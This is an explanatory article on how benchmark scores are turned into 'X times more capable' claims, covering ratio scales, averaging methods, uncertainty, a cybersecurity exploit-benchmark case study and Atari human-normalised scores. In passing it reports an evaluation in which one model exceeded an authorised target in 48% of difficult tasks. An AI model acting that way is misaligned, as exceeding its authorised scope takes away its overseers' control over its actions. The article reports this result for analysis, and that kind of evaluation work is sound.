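# How many benchmark results become one claim that an AI model is "X times more capable"

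## What "X times more capable" would have to mean

People who build, test, report on or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often sum up its progress in one number, saying for example that a new model is ten times better than the last one, that progress has doubled, or that a rival country trails by 2.7%. A model here is a trained program like those inside ChatGPT or Claude, and a *multiplier claim* is a statement that one model, or one period of progress, is X times another. Some multiplier claims only help to sell a product, but others are used in forecasts or in a company's rules for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

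Nearly all claims that a model is "X times more capable" start from benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be biology questions, software bugs to repair or web forms to fill in, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things that people read into such a score: how well the model does on those exact questions, and how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions from which the benchmark is a sample. "More capable" is a broader claim than either, since hardly anyone who uses the phrase means only that a model is better at, for example, biology questions.

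### Four choices behind one number

Turning scores into a multiplier means deciding which tests to use, what to compare the model with, how to combine the results, and what to do with tests that have become too easy.

Developers choose which scores they publish. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, two leading American models, were released without published scores on MMLU (a long multiple-choice exam across many subjects) or MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Indian models do best on these two tests. The American developers probably left them out for a harmless reason, which is that the best models now score so high on both that the results barely separate them. But a developer can also leave a test out to save money or to look better, and outsiders often can't tell why.

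Someone then has to choose the denominator. It can be the score of an earlier or rival model, called the *reference model*. Almost any new release looks like a huge improvement over a two-year-old model, but it may show little improvement over last month's best rival. The denominator can also be a *human baseline*, the performance of people on the same tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, expresses the best score on each test as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. However, a human baseline applies to only one test, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that it is not much use once a harder test replaces that one.

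An *aggregate* is one number computed from the scores on several benchmarks or tasks. It depends heavily on the kind of average used and on how the tests are divided. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from its own method, in which splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the aggregate, although no question has changed. The appropriate summary figure also depends on its purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

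A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Dropping saturated tests is standard practice and often sensible. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, left out four for this reason. But dropping them also raises the multiplier. Suppose a new model doubles its predecessor's score on a hard test and matches it on an easy one, where both get 99%. The average multiplier is 1.5 with the easy test and 2 without it.

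### From 90% to 99%

Even if no one disputed any of the four choices, the multiplier would still be undetermined. For example, on a test of 100 questions, an older model might get 90 right and a newer one 99.

If the older model scores 90% on a benchmark and the newer one scores 99%, the newer model gives 99/90 = 1.1 times as many right answers, and the older model makes 10 times as many errors. The newer model's odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) are 99 to 1, 11 times as high as the older model's 9 to 1. For scores of p (older) and q (newer), the ratio of successes is q/p, the ratio of failures is (1−p)/(1−q), and the ratio of odds is their product, here 1.1 × 10 = 11.

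Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from data on blood pressure drugs and stroke. Treated patients had 0.6 times the risk of a stroke and 1.05 times the chance of avoiding one. The first ratio makes the effect sound large and the second makes it sound small, though both describe the same patients. The paper also cites two studies from 1992 in which the choice of scale changed how likely physicians were to prescribe a treatment.

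Each reading is useful in practice. If every right answer is worth a dollar, the newer model earns 1.1 times as much. If a person has to find and fix every mistake, the newer model leaves them a tenth of the work. Another reading counts nines. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by VentureBeat, said that 90% is "just the first nine" and that every further nine takes the same amount of work. The newer model has two nines and the older model has one, so the multiplier is 2.

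The ratio between two models also depends on the length of the job, because failures compound. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds independently, a model that is right 90% of the time per step finishes the job 35% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time per step finishes it 90% of the time, or 2.6 times as often. With fifty steps, the ratio is about 117.

The odds ratio would be the best candidate for a single measure of the gain in capability because, as Colnet and colleagues explain, counting failures instead of successes only inverts it. When a score rises from 90% to 99%, successes grow 1.1-fold and errors shrink tenfold, while the odds ratio is 11 for successes and 1/11 for failures. But a rise from 1% to 10% also gives an odds ratio of 11, although successes grow tenfold and errors hardly shrink. Some specialists in educational testing hold that "twice the odds" is a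 meaningful comparison of two students on a class of questions. Others reply, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports, that a statistical model of ability fits the answers equally well after any transformation that keeps the students in the same order, so nothing in the data favours odds.

All the readings share a more basic problem, which appears when someone adds 100 questions to the test without changing either model.

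| Test | Older model | Newer model | Times as many right | Times fewer wrong | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 questions | 90 | 99 | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| Plus 100 that both models get right | 190 | 199 | 1.05 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Plus 100 that both models get wrong | 90 | 99 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.2 |

The gain has fallen from tenfold to 9%, though neither model has changed. Each ratio depends on the particular list of questions as well as on the two models, whereas people ordinarily use "capability" to mean a property of the model itself.

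### What a ratio needs from its scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of why some numbers allow ratios and others don't. He sorted scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means harder, but not by any stated amount. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is set by convention. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, as length, weight and counts do.

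A multiplier claim is meaningful only if the ratio stays the same under every permitted change of the scale's zero and unit. Ratios of Celsius or Fahrenheit temperatures don't meet this condition, because both scales put their zero at a convenient place. If it was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today, the ratio is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are 50 and 68 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, and there the ratio is 293 to 283, or about 1.035. This ratio is meaningful because only the size of the degree is a convention, and changing it doesn't affect the ratio.

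Ratios of differences on an interval scale stay the same when the units change. A rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10, and the same rises in Fahrenheit, 36 and 18 degrees, also differ by a factor of two. It therefore makes sense to say that one place is warming twice as fast as another, but not that it is twice as hot.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. A model's place on a leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one shared scale, would be interval, with an arbitrary zero. Training time and energy use are ratio scales. A test score of 90 is on a ratio scale as a count of right answers, so "1.1 times as many right answers" is a sound claim. It is not on a ratio scale as a measure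 of ability, and a later table by Stevens, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, puts raw scores among the ordinal scales. A model that scores zero on a hard exam can still have some ability. Adding a hundred questions that everyone gets right, like the extra questions in the table above, raises every score by 100, which amounts to choosing a new zero, and nobody can say which zero is right.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that users of Stevens's scheme overlook both the classical criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. But ratios change when the zero moves, which is a fact of arithmetic and would be true even if the rest of the scheme were wrong.

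*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes what a ratio scale for AI ability would have to look like. Its measure of ability uses a reference machine, itself an AI model, to work out how difficult each question is. On a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only multiply the scores by a constant, as in converting Kelvin to Rankine, and should not add an offset, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This is a fair test, and few aggregates come with anything like it. Perrier raises a more basic doubt. When one model wins on some tasks and loses on others, there may be no single scale on which to place them both.

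Some multiplier claims are easy to justify because they are about something other than ability. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI claims that the model completes web tasks 1.9 times faster than the product it replaces. Minutes have a true zero, so the ratio is valid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of task they can handle, which is also an amount of time.

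### How far chance can move the number

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, so its score is an estimate. A *confidence interval* is the range around that score in which the true value plausibly lies. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value.

If an older model misses 10 questions on a 100-question test and a newer model misses 1, the newer model makes 10 times fewer errors. Had it missed 2, the multiplier would have been 5. A standard approximation, crude with so few errors, gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 77 for the ratio of errors. The newer model also gets 1.1 times as many questions right. This multiplier is less impressive but far more certain, with an interval of about 1.03 to 1.18.

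Real comparisons have the same weakness. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) tested two versions of an AI system on the same 120 questions. One got 108 right and the other 112, so "a third fewer errors" would be accurate (8 against 12). But the versions differed on only six questions, with the better scorer right on five and the other right on one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

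### The ceiling

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, which limits how many times more right answers a later model can give than a reference model. The limit is 100 divided by the reference model's percentage score, so it is 5 for a model at 20%, 2 at 50%, and 1.11 at 90%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Its successors can give at most 1.02 times as many right answers there, however capable they are.

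The true ceiling may be even lower, because benchmarks contain faulty questions and wrong answer keys. Stanford HAI cites a review that put the share of invalid questions at 2% on one common mathematics test and 42% on another. The share across the whole of the second test may be much smaller than 42%, because the chart behind that figure is labeled "Precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of the 50 most suspect questions that prove faulty.

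Error ratios behave the opposite way near the ceiling, growing without limit as the newer model's errors approach zero and becoming undefined at zero. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but it can't be expressed as a finite multiplier.

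A test stops separating models some way before any of them reaches 100%. *SimGuide* (2026) compared methods of giving an AI planner information about its user, and ran the same five comparisons with three different models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, all five showed a reliable difference. With GPT-4o three did, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 only two, because several methods already scored perfectly on most tasks.

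Deciding when a test is saturated also takes judgement. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score so far. By their index, nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated. To keep a few huge tests from dominating, they calculate uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so a test of 10,000 counts as one of 100. This widens the margin of error and makes more tests look saturated. When they used the real numbers, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands, from very low to very high saturation. Anyone who drops saturated tests from an aggregate has to choose a cutoff, and the multiplier depends on that choice.

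## One pair of models, with multipliers from 1.3 to 66

In July 2026 Anthropic published test results by which one of its models could be called 1.3, 2, 10 or 66 times as good as another at the same kind of work. The stronger model is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June to a small group of vetted partners. The weaker one is Claude Opus 4.8, its most capable generally available model until that month. Newer versions have since replaced Mythos 5, but the pair is still useful because Anthropic ran both models on the same tests and published many of the raw counts.

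The figures come from cybersecurity tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a third model, Claude Opus 5. A system card is the report of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. In some of the tests, a model has to find flaws in software. In others, it has to write an *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended. Anthropic turned off the safeguards that normally block such work.

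### Five results from three tests

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model collects up to 16 "flags" on each attempt, one for each stage it reaches on the way to a complete exploit. The published results include the average number of flags per attempt and the number of complete exploits. Anthropic ran every model in two ways, either leaving it alone or telling it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average uses only the second kind of attempt, but the count of complete exploits uses both, for a total of 410 attempts per model.

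OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, built on about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without hints, and Anthropic grades the most severe thing the model does with that flaw. The published result is the share of targets on which the model scored above zero.

The Firefox test starts from 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the browser, with five attempts at each, or 250 in all. A complete exploit scores 1 and partial progress scores 0.5. The two results are the number of complete exploits and the share of attempts with at least partial success.

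| Result | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 10.80 | 5.56 | 1.9 | 32.8 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 132 | 2 | 66 | 31.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 80.0% | 38.5% | 2.1 | 41.5 |
| Firefox, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 221 | 22 | 10 | 79.6 |
| Firefox, attempts with any success | 90.0% | 68.8% | 1.3 | 21.2 |

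The results rank differently in the last column. The 66-fold gain is by far the largest ratio, but it is the fourth largest of the five in percentage points.

The two Firefox ratios come from the same 250 attempts per model. Opus 4.8 made some progress in 172 attempts and finished 22 of those (13%). Mythos 5 made some progress in 225 and finished 221 of those (98%). Mythos 5 therefore made progress 1.3 times as often and, when it did, finished 7.7 times as often, so overall it finished about 10 times as often (1.3 × 7.7). The gap between 1.9 and 66 on ExploitBench has a similar cause, since Opus 4.8 gets about a third of the way on average but almost never reaches the end.

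*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the same divide in public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. It concludes that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, partly because companies had also begun to spend much more on looking for them.

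Neither 1.3 nor 66 is a mistake. The small ratios matter more to a company that wants to find and patch its own flaws, while the large ones matter more to someone worried about attackers. An unskilled attacker can do little with an unfinished exploit. Even the large ratios leave out parts of a real attack, because ExploitBench, as The Decoder noted, does not yet measure whether a model can find new flaws or turn an exploit into a full attack.

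### Averaging the five

There are several common ways to combine the five ratios into one number. The *arithmetic mean* adds them up and divides by five. The *geometric mean* multiplies them together and takes the fifth root. The *harmonic mean* divides 1 by each ratio, takes the arithmetic mean of the results, and divides 1 by that mean. It is the right average for some speeds. For example, a driver who goes out at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h averages 40 km/h, not 45. The *median* is the middle ratio when all five are sorted by size.

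| Aggregate | The five ratios | With Mythos 5 as the reference model | With 3 exploits for Opus 4.8 instead of 2 | With two more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.3 | 2.7 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Geometric mean | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.7 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Median | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The arithmetic mean of 16.3 is mostly one result, because the 66 supplies 81% of the sum.

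The second column reverses the division, with Mythos 5 as the reference model. Opus 4.8 then scores 0.51, 0.015, 0.48, 0.10 and 0.76 of Mythos 5's results. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 0.375, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in favor of Mythos 5. The arithmetic mean therefore gives 16.3 or 2.7 from the same data, depending on which model is in the denominator. Ratios above 1 have no upper limit, while their inverses must lie between 0 and 1, so a huge advantage on one benchmark dominates the first average but adds almost nothing to the second.

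The geometric mean avoids this because inverting every ratio also inverts their product, and therefore the root of that product. Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued for it in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), using an example of three computer processors running five programs, with each time expressed as a multiple of a reference processor's time. The arithmetic mean made processor R the fastest when R was the reference, and processor M the fastest when M was the reference. The geometric mean gave the same order whichever processor they used as the reference.

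Swapping the two models also inverts the median in the table, as it always does for an odd number of ratios. But the median fails a stricter test that the geometric mean passes. Comparing two models through a third should give the same result as comparing them directly. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on the same five measures. By the median, Opus 5 is 2.06 times Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is 1.07 times Opus 5, which multiply to 2.2, but the direct comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 gives 2.1. The arithmetic means multiply to 14.8 instead of 16.3. The geometric means are 4.26 and 1.20, and their product is 5.1, the same as in the direct comparison.

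In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), the computer engineer James E. Smith granted that the geometric mean was consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He argued that a summary of processor speed should track something the user experiences, namely the total time to run the work. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and computer B runs them in 10 and 100. The geometric mean is 31.6 seconds for both computers, but A takes 1,001 seconds in total and B takes 110.

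Smith's objection is stronger here because, unlike flags and crashes, running times can at least be added together. There is also no task that Mythos 5 does 5.1 times as often as Opus 4.8. The closest equivalent to Smith's total is the number of complete exploits across all three tests. Mythos 5 produced 366 (132 and 221 on the other two tests and 13 on OSS-Fuzz) and Opus 4.8 produced 24, a ratio of 15. That ratio compares actual counts, but it depends on how many attempts each test included. With twice as many Firefox attempts and the same success rates, it would be 13.

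The last column of the table adds two tests that the five ratios leave out. On CyScenarioBench, which simulates multi-stage attacks, Mythos 5 scored 47.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 24.4%. On CyberGym, which Anthropic used in June and dropped in July as saturated, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, a ratio of 1.07. Adding both tests reduces the geometric mean from 5.1 to 3.6.

A published figure can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, issued in June, reports that Opus 4.8 scored above zero on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets. But the earlier system card for Opus 4.8 reports that the model *failed* to score on 61.5%, which agrees with the July figure of 38.5%. The June card almost certainly gives the failure rate as the success rate. Anyone who used it would have found an OSS-Fuzz ratio of 1.3 instead of 2.1 and a geometric mean of 4.7. The arithmetic mean would hardly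 have changed, because the ratio of 66 is so large that the smaller ratios, and any errors in them, have little effect on it.

### A denominator of two

The multiplier of 66 is based on two successful exploits by Opus 4.8. With three, the ratio would be 44, and with one, 132. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 265 for the ratio, but it assumes that the 410 attempts were independent. They were not, because each model made ten attempts at every flaw, so the true range is probably wider.

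Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model on the same list, averaged 4.18 flags on ExploitBench and completed no exploits. Mythos 5 therefore averaged 2.6 times as many flags, but its exploit multiplier over Sonnet 5 is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Statisticians often get around a zero by adding half a success to each count. That changes Mythos 5's exploit multiplier over Opus 4.8 from 66 to 53 and gives it a multiplier of 265 over Sonnet 5, which comes almost entirely from the added half.

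The largest multipliers tend to be the least certain, because they appear when the older model has only just begun to succeed at something and its score comes from a handful of lucky attempts. A few months later, the older model in the comparison has a higher score, so the multiplier between new models shrinks even if progress is just as fast. Mythos 5 completed only 1.3 times as many ExploitBench exploits as Opus 5, which came out six weeks after it.

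The way a test runs can also easily change small scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and found that one choice in the set-up could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case the testing software stopped a model at its first line break, before it had answered anything, and removing that rule raised its score by 86 points. The benchmarks mostly consist of questions about security, not attempts to write exploits, and the worst faults affected only one or a few models. But a fault distorts the ratio between two models most when it affects only one of them. Anthropic also made set-up choices on ExploitBench, such as raising the time limit per attempt from 5 hours to 12.

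### Which model to beat

The choice of reference model can affect the multiplier more than the choice of test. Mythos 5 produced 221 complete exploits in 250 attempts (88.4%) on the Firefox test, but its multiplier depends on which model it is compared with.

| Reference model | Complete Firefox exploits | Mythos 5's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 1.7 |
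| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | undefined |

Each comparison answers a reasonable question. A partner who already had Mythos Preview would want the first row, which shows how much the upgrade adds. A customer who had only had access to Opus 4.8 would want the third, but that customer could not get Mythos 5 either. The public version of the same model is Claude Fable 5, which at its release passed requests it recognised as cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8. In the June card, Anthropic described Fable 5's performance on such tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so the multiplier for the general public was about 1.

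People who repeat a multiplier can also attach it to the wrong reference model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The blogger tokenmixai put "90x More Firefox Exploits" in the headline of *Claude Mythos vs Opus 4.8*. The 90 is 181 divided by 2, so it is a comparison with Opus 4.6. Against Opus 4.8, Anthropic's figures were 70.8% and 8.8%, a ratio of about 8.

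Another Firefox ratio comes from outside the laboratory. Mozilla, the browser's maker, announced that Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 security flaws in Firefox 150, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. The ratio is about 12, but the two searches covered different versions of the browser and may not have involved equal effort. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes small experiments with Opus 4.6, followed by a much larger search with many jobs running in parallel. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to Mozilla searching more.

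### What companies and the press chose

Anthropic did not advertise the multiplier of 66. Its launch post for Mythos 5 claimed "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" but gave no multiplier for the gain over Opus 4.8, and it told existing users of Mythos Preview to expect something comparable or somewhat stronger. The most prominent contrast in the June system card was the complete-exploit rate on Firefox, 88.4% against 8.8%. The trade publication Research & Development World had already used that measure when Opus 4.8 came out, to show how far the model trailed Mythos Preview, while warning that test versions did not always match. At the launch of Mythos 5, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gave no ratio and instead reported that a Mythos model wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

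The Firefox rate is a defensible choice, since both models made 250 attempts and the denominator is 22 instead of 2. It also shows the largest gain in percentage points. Counting failures instead of successes gives 228 against 29, a slightly smaller multiplier of 7.9. The odds ratio is 79.

Independent evaluators used other measures and reported less dramatic results. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the release and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". Most of these tasks did not involve hacking, and they were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A model can be 66 times ahead on one count and only a few months ahead of the trend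 overall because older models were also improving quickly.

Other launch claims can't be broken down in this way, because the companies give only the multiplier. In the Mythos 5 launch post, Anthropic wrote that its protein design experts had "accelerated aspects of the drug design process by around 10 times". A tenfold time saving is a meaningful quantity, but the post doesn't identify the aspects, give the hours before and after, or explain how they were measured. Anthropic also wrote in the post that Fable 5 reached the last act of a card game three times more often than Opus 4.8, but didn't give the number of games, so the multiplier could come from 3 games against 1.

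When Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025, he called it "an order of magnitude more capable" than Grok 2 but gave no scale for checking this. The factor of ten in xAI's written announcement was for the computing power used in training, compared with earlier leading models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, xAI reported about 56% for Grok 2 and 75% for Grok 3. That gain can be expressed as 1.3 times as many right answers, a 1.8-fold reduction in wrong answers, or 2.4 times the odds of a right answer. A harder test might have shown a tenfold gain, but a claim about capability in general needs more than one such test.

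### How people read a ratio

Most of the evidence on how readers respond to such numbers comes from medicine. In 1995 the British drug safety authority warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had gone from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, according to Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007). Many women stopped taking the pill, and the paper cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Because this was not an experiment, other features of the warning may have contributed.

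Experiments also suggest that results are more persuasive when described in relative terms. Lachlan Forrow and colleagues, in *Absolutely Relative* (1992), sent physicians the results of drug trials, described once as a relative change and once as an absolute one. Of 235 physicians, 108 reacted differently to the two descriptions of the same result, and 97 of those 108 were more inclined to treat after reading the relative version. David Malenka and colleagues (1993) asked 470 patients to imagine being ill and choose between two equally effective drugs, one described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% chose the drug described in relative terms, and 15% chose the other. Elie Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 such studies and found that people understood the two formats about equally well, but judged the relative one to show a larger effect and found it more persuasive.

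These findings carry over only in part. The participants were doctors and patients weighing a treatment, often an imaginary one, while a reader of technology news has less at stake and may discount a company's boasts. More importantly, the absolute change in the medical examples is tiny, so an extra clot for every 7,000 women sounds much less alarming than a doubling. Mythos 5's 66-fold gain on ExploitBench is a rise from 0.5% of attempts to 32%, which would not have looked small even if given as percentages.

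The absolute figures also mean less than they do in medicine. One in 7,000 is a real woman's risk, whereas a 32% success rate on ExploitBench applies to 41 flaws that the test's designers selected, and a different selection could have made it 5% or 80%. The percentages show how the ratio arose, but not how likely an attack is.

The simplest finding, that people react to a ratio without asking what it is a ratio of, does apply here. "Sixty-six times as many exploits" could describe a rise from 2 to 132 or from 200 to 13,200, and luck affects the first ratio much more. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend giving absolute numbers, which here would be 132 exploits in 410 attempts against 2 in 410.

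## Atari scores measured against a human player

The first long debate among machine learning researchers about this kind of multiplier concerned scores on old video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned Atari 2600 games such as Pong and Space Invaders into a benchmark for *agents*, programs that learn by trial and error which moves raise the score. Averaging raw points across games would be meaningless, because 21 is a perfect score in Pong but a very low one in Asterix, where good agents score nearly a million.

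In 2015 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that their agent DQN had reached a level comparable to a professional games tester's across 49 games. To put the games on one scale they used the *human-normalised score*. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

An agent that presses buttons at random gets 0% and the human gets 100%. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6, so a perfect score of 21 is 118%.

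Subtracting the random-play score solves the arbitrary-zero problem for a single game, because the percentage is a ratio of two differences, like the claim that one place is warming twice as fast as another. The arguments were about the effects of averaging dozens of these ratios and about which human player to use as the baseline.

### Fifty times human, or twenty

In 2019 DeepMind's agent MuZero set a record on the full set of 57 games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported a mean human-normalised score of 4,999% and a median of 2,041%. They also published the score for every game, of which these are eight:

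| Game | Random play | Human | MuZero | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 476,764 | 28,487% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 143,972 | 27,665% |
| Krull | 1,598 | 2,666 | 269,358 | 25,083% |
| River Raid | 1,339 | 17,118 | 323,417 | 2,041% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −101% |

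Time Pilot, Assault and Krull account for 29% of the total used to calculate MuZero's mean human-normalized score, and the top ten games account for 61%. In Time Pilot, the human scored only 1,661 points more than random play, so every 1,661 points MuZero gains there adds 100 percentage points to its normalized score. If the human had scored another 1,661 points, MuZero's normalized score in Time Pilot would halve, and its mean over all 57 games would drop by 250 percentage points.

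The human scores do vary by that much. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero from starting positions taken from expert play, with a separate set of human scores. Its result fell from 28,487% to 16,936% in Time Pilot. In Ms. Pac-Man it fell from 3,659% to 1,518%, mostly because the human score was 15,375 instead of 6,952.

The median of 2,041% is MuZero's result on River Raid, with 28 games above it and 28 below. MuZero lost to the human in six games, and in Skiing and Solaris it did worse than random play. These failures don't affect the median and hardly affect the mean. *The Reactor* (2017) makes the same criticism about hard games. Scoring 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge raises an agent's median no more than scoring zero, because both scores are below human level. The paper suggests ranking the agents on each game and averaging the ranks, which is robust but doesn't measure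 how many times better one agent is.

The geometric mean, which gave consistent results for Mythos 5, doesn't work here either, because a single zero score makes the whole mean zero and some scores are negative.

The choice between mean and median also affects comparisons between agents. MuZero's mean score is 2.9 times that of Ape-X, an earlier agent, while its median score is 4.7 times as high.

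### The middle half of the scores

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed two replacements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The *interquartile mean* pools the scores from every training run on every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The *optimality gap* measures how far an agent falls short of a target, usually human level, and gives no credit for exceeding it. With human level as the target, an agent that scores 60% of human level in a game has a gap of 40 percentage points, and one that scores 28,000% has a gap of zero.

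MuZero's published scores illustrate how the four measures work. The last column shows what the measures would be if MuZero had done no better than random play in its 28 weakest games.

| Summary of 57 games | MuZero as published | With its 28 weakest games at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,999% | 4,739% |
| Median | 2,041% | 2,041% |
| Interquartile mean | 2,574% | 2,102% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 12% | 49% |

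If an agent had learned nothing about almost half the games, its mean would fall by 5%, its median would stay the same and its interquartile mean would fall by 18%. Only the optimality gap would make the failure obvious. The interquartile mean is a better average, but it leaves out the 14 weakest games, including all six that MuZero lost.

Agarwal and colleagues were mainly worried about chance, however. Training the same agent twice gives different results, and because training takes a lot of computation, most researchers had published scores from only three to ten runs. On Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark with 26 games and only two to three hours of play in each, they trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each and measured how much the median varied between small samples of runs. They found that estimating the median reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement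 with the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean required far fewer runs.

Some published rankings were unreliable. Earlier papers had ranked the algorithms OTR and CURL above another, DER, but with more runs, DER looked possibly better than OTR and almost certainly better than CURL. CURL's published result was the best of ten evaluations made during training, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher. In the version of the benchmark with much longer training, M-IQN had a higher published median than an older algorithm, Rainbow, but their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The order of the algorithms also changed with the choice of average.

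These intervals cover only random variation between training runs. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, to account for the choice of games, the intervals became much wider. The wider intervals are more relevant to anyone who reads "50 times human" as a statement about ability rather than about 57 particular games.

### Which human

The human in DeepMind's 2015 comparison was a professional tester with about two hours of practice at each game. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde called this a beginner baseline and proposed using the human world record instead, which they found for 58 games.

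On the tester's scale, the record holders have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Few people would say the best players are 993 times as good as a professional tester, so the mean is misleading for humans too. MuZero's mean of 4,999% is a twentieth of the record holders' mean, but its median is nearly half of theirs.

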